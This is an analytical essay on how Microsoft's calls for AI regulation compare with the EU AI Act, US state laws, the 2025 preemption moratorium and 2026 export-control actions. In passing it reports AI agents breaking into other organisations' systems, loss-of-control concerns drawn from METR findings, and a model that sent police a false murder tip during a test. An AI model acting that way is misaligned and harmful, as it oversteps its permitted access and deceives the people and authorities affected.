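The Act addresses this by requiring developers to keep records and check for bias in advance. To test for racial bias, a developer may need data about people's race, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use this data to test for bias, under strict safeguards, and the omnibus extended that permission to deployers and to developers of other systems. This is a good counterexample to Microsoft's argument, because stricter enforcement of existing privacy law would have made the discrimination harder to find.

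Smith acknowledged that most of the relevant laws predated AI, but Microsoft did not propose a general duty for private companies to test their systems for discrimination. A large bank that expects regulators to examine its lending might test anyway, while a small employer with a hiring tool probably would not. The EU's approach to these uses looks better as written, but nobody will know how well it works until the duties have applied for some time.

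### Do use tiers target the wrong systems?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus mainly bought the EU more time. The EU acknowledged in the omnibus that compliance had become a heavier burden than it expected, but it attributed this to late standards and slow preparations by national governments rather than to the tiers. A delay is a reasonable response to those problems, but it doesn't help a developer whose fairly harmless product is on the high-risk list.

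Some of the difficulty comes from classifying systems by the purpose their developers state. According to the law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, regulators would look mainly at a system's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. If a broad purpose includes one high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk. A general office assistant advertised partly for sorting CVs could therefore carry the full set of duties, even if most customers use it only to draft letters.

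Sorting AI by intended use can miss harmful systems. Annex III covers AI whose developers intend it to influence how people vote, but EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* argues that even targeting political advertisements hardly fits the definition. No developer would list helping to design a biological weapon as an intended purpose of a general-purpose model. This gap is the best argument for Microsoft's focus on highly capable models, and the EU partly accepted that argument when it added separate rules for them.

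Those rules still leave a gap before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. The Commission expects developers to notify it while they are working on a model with systemic risk, but most of the duties would come too late if someone stole the model or its developer lost control of it during development. METR's findings about agents inside AI companies make loss of control more than a theoretical concern. Microsoft's datacentre licence would have given somewhat more protection at this stage, at least against theft.

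## What has Microsoft said since about state laws and a federal law?

Smith kept calling for AI regulation after the 2023 hearing. In Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), he suggested that the most powerful technology in the world should have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. He was still using the comparison in October 2026. It doesn't specify what kind of regulation he wants, which could be the licensing plan or something much weaker.

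On 1 November 2024 Microsoft published *AI for startups*, which Smith and Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, wrote with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The four asked lawmakers to focus on people who misuse AI and to avoid creating new barriers for young companies. The Blueprint instead emphasised duties on developers that would apply before anyone misused their models. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a high licensing threshold would exempt nearly every start-up. But Andreessen and Horowitz were surprising co-authors for a company that had asked for licences, since their firm had spent much of that year campaigning against a California bill on frontier models.

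### How close are the state laws to the Blueprint?

While Congress debated, several states wrote AI laws of their own. Five matter most here:

- California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans, outside audits and a means of shutdown for the most expensive models.
- Colorado's AI Act, as the state passed it in 2024, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.
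- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports.
- Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028.

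SB 1047 came closest to what Microsoft had proposed. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, much like the "know your customer" part of KY3C. The shutdown duty resembled a safety brake, though Microsoft had wanted brakes only on systems that control infrastructure. The bill did not require a licence. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The same objection would apply to Microsoft's plan, at least until the agency replaced the plan's compute threshold with one based on capabilities.

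Colorado's law is further from the Blueprint, which would have left lending and hiring mainly to existing law. For frontier models, the other three laws are milder than the Blueprint, because they require developers to publish and report but not to get permission before releasing a model.

These similarities don't show whether Microsoft supported or opposed any of the five. A company can like the idea behind a bill and still object to its wording, or to a state passing it. Fred Humphries, who runs Microsoft's US government affairs, publicly made the second objection in 2025. He warned against 50 states having "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. His remark was about the number of different laws and did not single out any of them.

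State laws can differ without conflicting, though the worry about conflicts is reasonable. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. A true conflict would arise if one state required something that another prohibited, or if two states demanded incompatible tests of the same model. Without such a conflict, having many state laws mostly means more spending on lawyers and paperwork, and the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country.

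### What did Smith tell the Senate in May 2025?

Smith testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, alongside Altman, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. The four pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support against China, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also wrote that they urged a "hands-off approach", and called this a notable shift for some industry leaders, such as Altman.

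Both accounts describe the witnesses as a group, so they are only moderately good evidence of Smith's own view. The hearings' different subjects also explain part of the change. In 2023 the senators had invited him to discuss legislation on AI oversight, whereas the 2025 hearing was about American strength in computing. *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony, addressed that subject.

Smith did support some role for government. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the witnesses whether the country needed NIST to support the development of standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Smith, Su and Intrator answer yes, while Altman says he doesn't think it is needed but that it can be helpful. Smith's answer fits the first point of the Blueprint but falls well short of the third, because companies can ignore a NIST standard unless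 a law or contract requires them to follow it.

A hands-off approach is very hard to reconcile with an agency that can stop a company from releasing a model. Senators could notice the change in Smith's tone without him renouncing licensing, and anyone who opposed a licensing bill in 2025 could have cited this hearing in support.

### Did Microsoft lobby for the ten-year moratorium?

That spring, Republicans in Congress added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the National Conference of State Legislatures called the moratorium a clear overreach that endangered children's privacy and safety.

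Microsoft joined Google, Meta and Amazon in urging the Senate to approve the moratorium, according to TechStory, which cited the Financial Times. Bloomberg Government reported that companies largely left the lobbying to trade associations. It named the US Chamber of Commerce, which supported the provision because it would stop "confusing" state and local rules, and INCOMPAS, a technology and telecommunications group that includes Microsoft. Both reports can be true, since companies often lobby through associations, but a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants. OpenAI lobbied more openly for a moratorium and cited SB 1047 as a reason, according to *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*.

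Humphries' remark about 50 conflicting approaches is Microsoft's own statement, made while lobbyists were trying to save the moratorium. It supports the moratorium's purpose but does not quite endorse a ten-year ban.

In June 2025, however, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, told a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that scientists should explain to officials who talked of "no regulation" that "this is going to hold us back". Tech.co's *Microsoft Scientist* quotes him as adding that guidance, regulation and reliability controls help the field move faster. In a story about the moratorium, the Guardian first reported that Horvitz had criticised bans on regulation, but later changed its wording to say that he thought regulation could speed up progress if "done properly". The later wording is probably fairer to him, because in the remarks that iAfrica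 quotes, he warned against slogans like "no regulation" and did not mention state law.

The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which is close to what Horvitz was warning about. He was speaking to fellow scientists, not announcing company policy, so his remarks show that Microsoft's senior staff did not all talk about regulation in the same way, but not that the company opposed the ban.

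On 1 July 2025 the Senate passed the tax bill without the moratorium, which supporters had tried to save by cutting it to five years. The moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving vehicles, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Humphries's complaint about conflicting approaches to AI "safety and security" could justify a narrower measure, but it is a poor reason to stop a state from banning faked pornography.

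### Preemption after the moratorium

In December 2025, Trump tried another route by signing an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to prepare a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Even if every lawsuit succeeded, companies would have fewer state rules but no national standard, so Microsoft would get only part of the uniformity that Humphries had asked for.

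In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also extend until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

The draft is shorter than the 2025 moratorium and narrower, since it concerns how companies develop AI, not how people use it. A law like Colorado's might partly survive because many of its duties fall on employers and lenders. The frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois would be much more exposed to preemption. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office, reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states asked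 Congress to reject the preemption, arguing that it would end states' ability to regulate the development of any AI model.

Microsoft's argument for a single national approach is stronger for a bill like this than for the moratorium, if the federal rules are good enough to replace what the states would lose. If they are not, three years is short enough for Congress to reconsider.

Smith was still not pressing for law on every subject. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work (Hersey, 2026). He argued that companies could act while governments debated. But the Blueprint had said that public safety should not depend on companies' self-restraint.

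### Why did Smith object to the use of export controls?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. It did so without any of the laws that Microsoft had proposed. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and limit early access to partners the government had vetted. By 9 July Fable 5 was available again and OpenAI had announced that it would release GPT-5.6.

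Earlier in June, Trump had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review of models before release and explicitly avoided licensing. Critics argued that the government had now built something like a licensing regime without legislation or clear rules. The government had not published its criteria for a "trusted partner" or for choosing which models to vet, and it had treated the two companies differently.

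Smith largely agreed with this criticism. In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on U.S. AI policy* (Nolan, 2026), he said that everyone was reluctant to call for regulation, but that the country already had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He argued that businesses could not plan without rules. He still thought the government was right to act on an urgent security concern, and that frontier models need to be assessed before release, but he complained that officials had found only one regulatory tool they could use.

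Export controls limit which foreign people and countries can obtain a technology, so they are a poor fit for the government's concern, which was apparently about anyone having the model. Smith said foreign politicians had misread the action as an attempt to cut off their countries in particular, when officials had wanted to take Fable away from everybody. Legal experts doubted that the controls would have survived a court challenge, because export controls were not designed for models that customers use over the internet.

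The agency Microsoft proposed in 2023 could have stopped or limited the release before millions of people and businesses depended on the model. But Microsoft never specified which test results should lead to a refusal, so a developer in 2026 could have faced much the same uncertainty under the Blueprint.

Smith asked for regulation that was not heavy-handed but had "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done". Either a licensing law or a narrower power to delay a release in an emergency would fit that description. Since the 2025 hearing, he had moved part of the way back towards the 2023 plan. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because it sells its customers access to other companies' models and is harmed when one suddenly becomes unavailable.

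### What did Smith ask for in October 2026?

In an interview released on the BBC's *Big Boss Interview* podcast on 11 October 2026, Smith called for global safety rules and said that washing machines faced more of them than AI did. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes three measures.

One of Smith's proposals was a safety brake, or emergency brake, for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. Much as in the Blueprint, he wanted brakes both at the companies that run the models and in the cloud infrastructure beneath them. Including autonomous devices may make the duty broader than what Microsoft suggested in 2023, which was to cover only systems that could do serious damage on a large scale. That would exclude most household robots.

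He also wanted the law to require incident reports. If AI agents "break loose" and get into someone's systems, the company responsible would have to tell the victim, as companies already must after many data breaches. A hospital, for example, could learn directly that an agent had entered its network and start repairs. This goes further than the Blueprint, under which licensed developers would have shared safety information with the regulator. It also differs from California's SB 53, which requires critical incidents to be reported to the state. The proposal responded to events such as one Anthropic had disclosed that month, in which one of its models, during a test, sent police a false tip about a murder.

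Smith considered the third measure, having government evaluators approve frontier models before release, the most important. Constantin presents this as something Smith wants, but the Smith quotation he gives is more cautious. It says that governments know how to certify other products and "should build on that knowledge and think about how to apply it to AI". If evaluators could withhold approval, the measure would effectively be a licensing requirement. Smith supported it with the same comparison to passenger aircraft he had used before the Senate in 2023.

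Smith put less emphasis on a new agency. He wanted the UK to lead because he thought its AI Security Institute had the best technical ability in the world to test models. But the institute has no legal power to stop a release, and it could not approve models for the American market unless the United States agreed. Smith thought the UK would have an easier time persuading the United States than the EU would. Microsoft has ties to the institute. In May 2026, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote a post about advancing AI evaluation with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

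Nadella also called for an emergency brake, according to the headline of Leong's *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that Smith, in Dublin on 13 October, urged companies and governments to move quickly on safety standards that the public could trust. He had told the BBC that voluntary pledges, such as one AI companies made at the White House, were a good step but no longer enough.

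Smith made these proposals in conversation, and they are far less detailed than the Blueprint. By 27 October, Microsoft's *Responsible AI* page, which collects the company's posts on the subject, listed no post whose title announced the proposals. To turn them into a bill, Congress would first have to decide which models need approval, who gives it, and what happens when a model fails.

### Has Microsoft been inconsistent?

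Critics say Microsoft supports regulation in general but resists specific rules. TechStory found a contradiction between Horvitz's remarks and Microsoft's reported lobbying for the moratorium. The Business Index's *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026) asked whether Microsoft was being noble or "quietly building a moat", that is, seeking rules that keep competitors out.

Microsoft's best reply is that it objects only to having 50 different sets of rules. It can consistently want a strict federal law and no state laws. The theory that Microsoft wants regulation to keep out competitors also doesn't fit well with its support for a federal law that overrides state laws. Microsoft can afford lawyers in every state and a small rival can't, so differing state laws would probably hurt the rival more. The proposal to license datacentres is a better example for the critics,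 because it could bring Microsoft's cloud business more customers.

However, the reply works only if Congress passes federal rules at the same time as it preempts state laws. The 2025 moratorium included no such rules, and that same spring Smith and other executives asked the Senate for light regulation. If the Financial Times was right about the lobbying, Microsoft was prepared to give up state regulation for ten years without any definite commitment from Congress in return.

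A more charitable explanation for Microsoft's later change is that it was responding to events. By October 2026, several AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Smith said the industry had "reached a point" where companies obviously needed to do more about safety. That is a good reason to want stronger rules than in 2025, but a weaker excuse for Microsoft's 2025 position, because the company had argued two years earlier that governments should write the rules before the dangerous models arrived.
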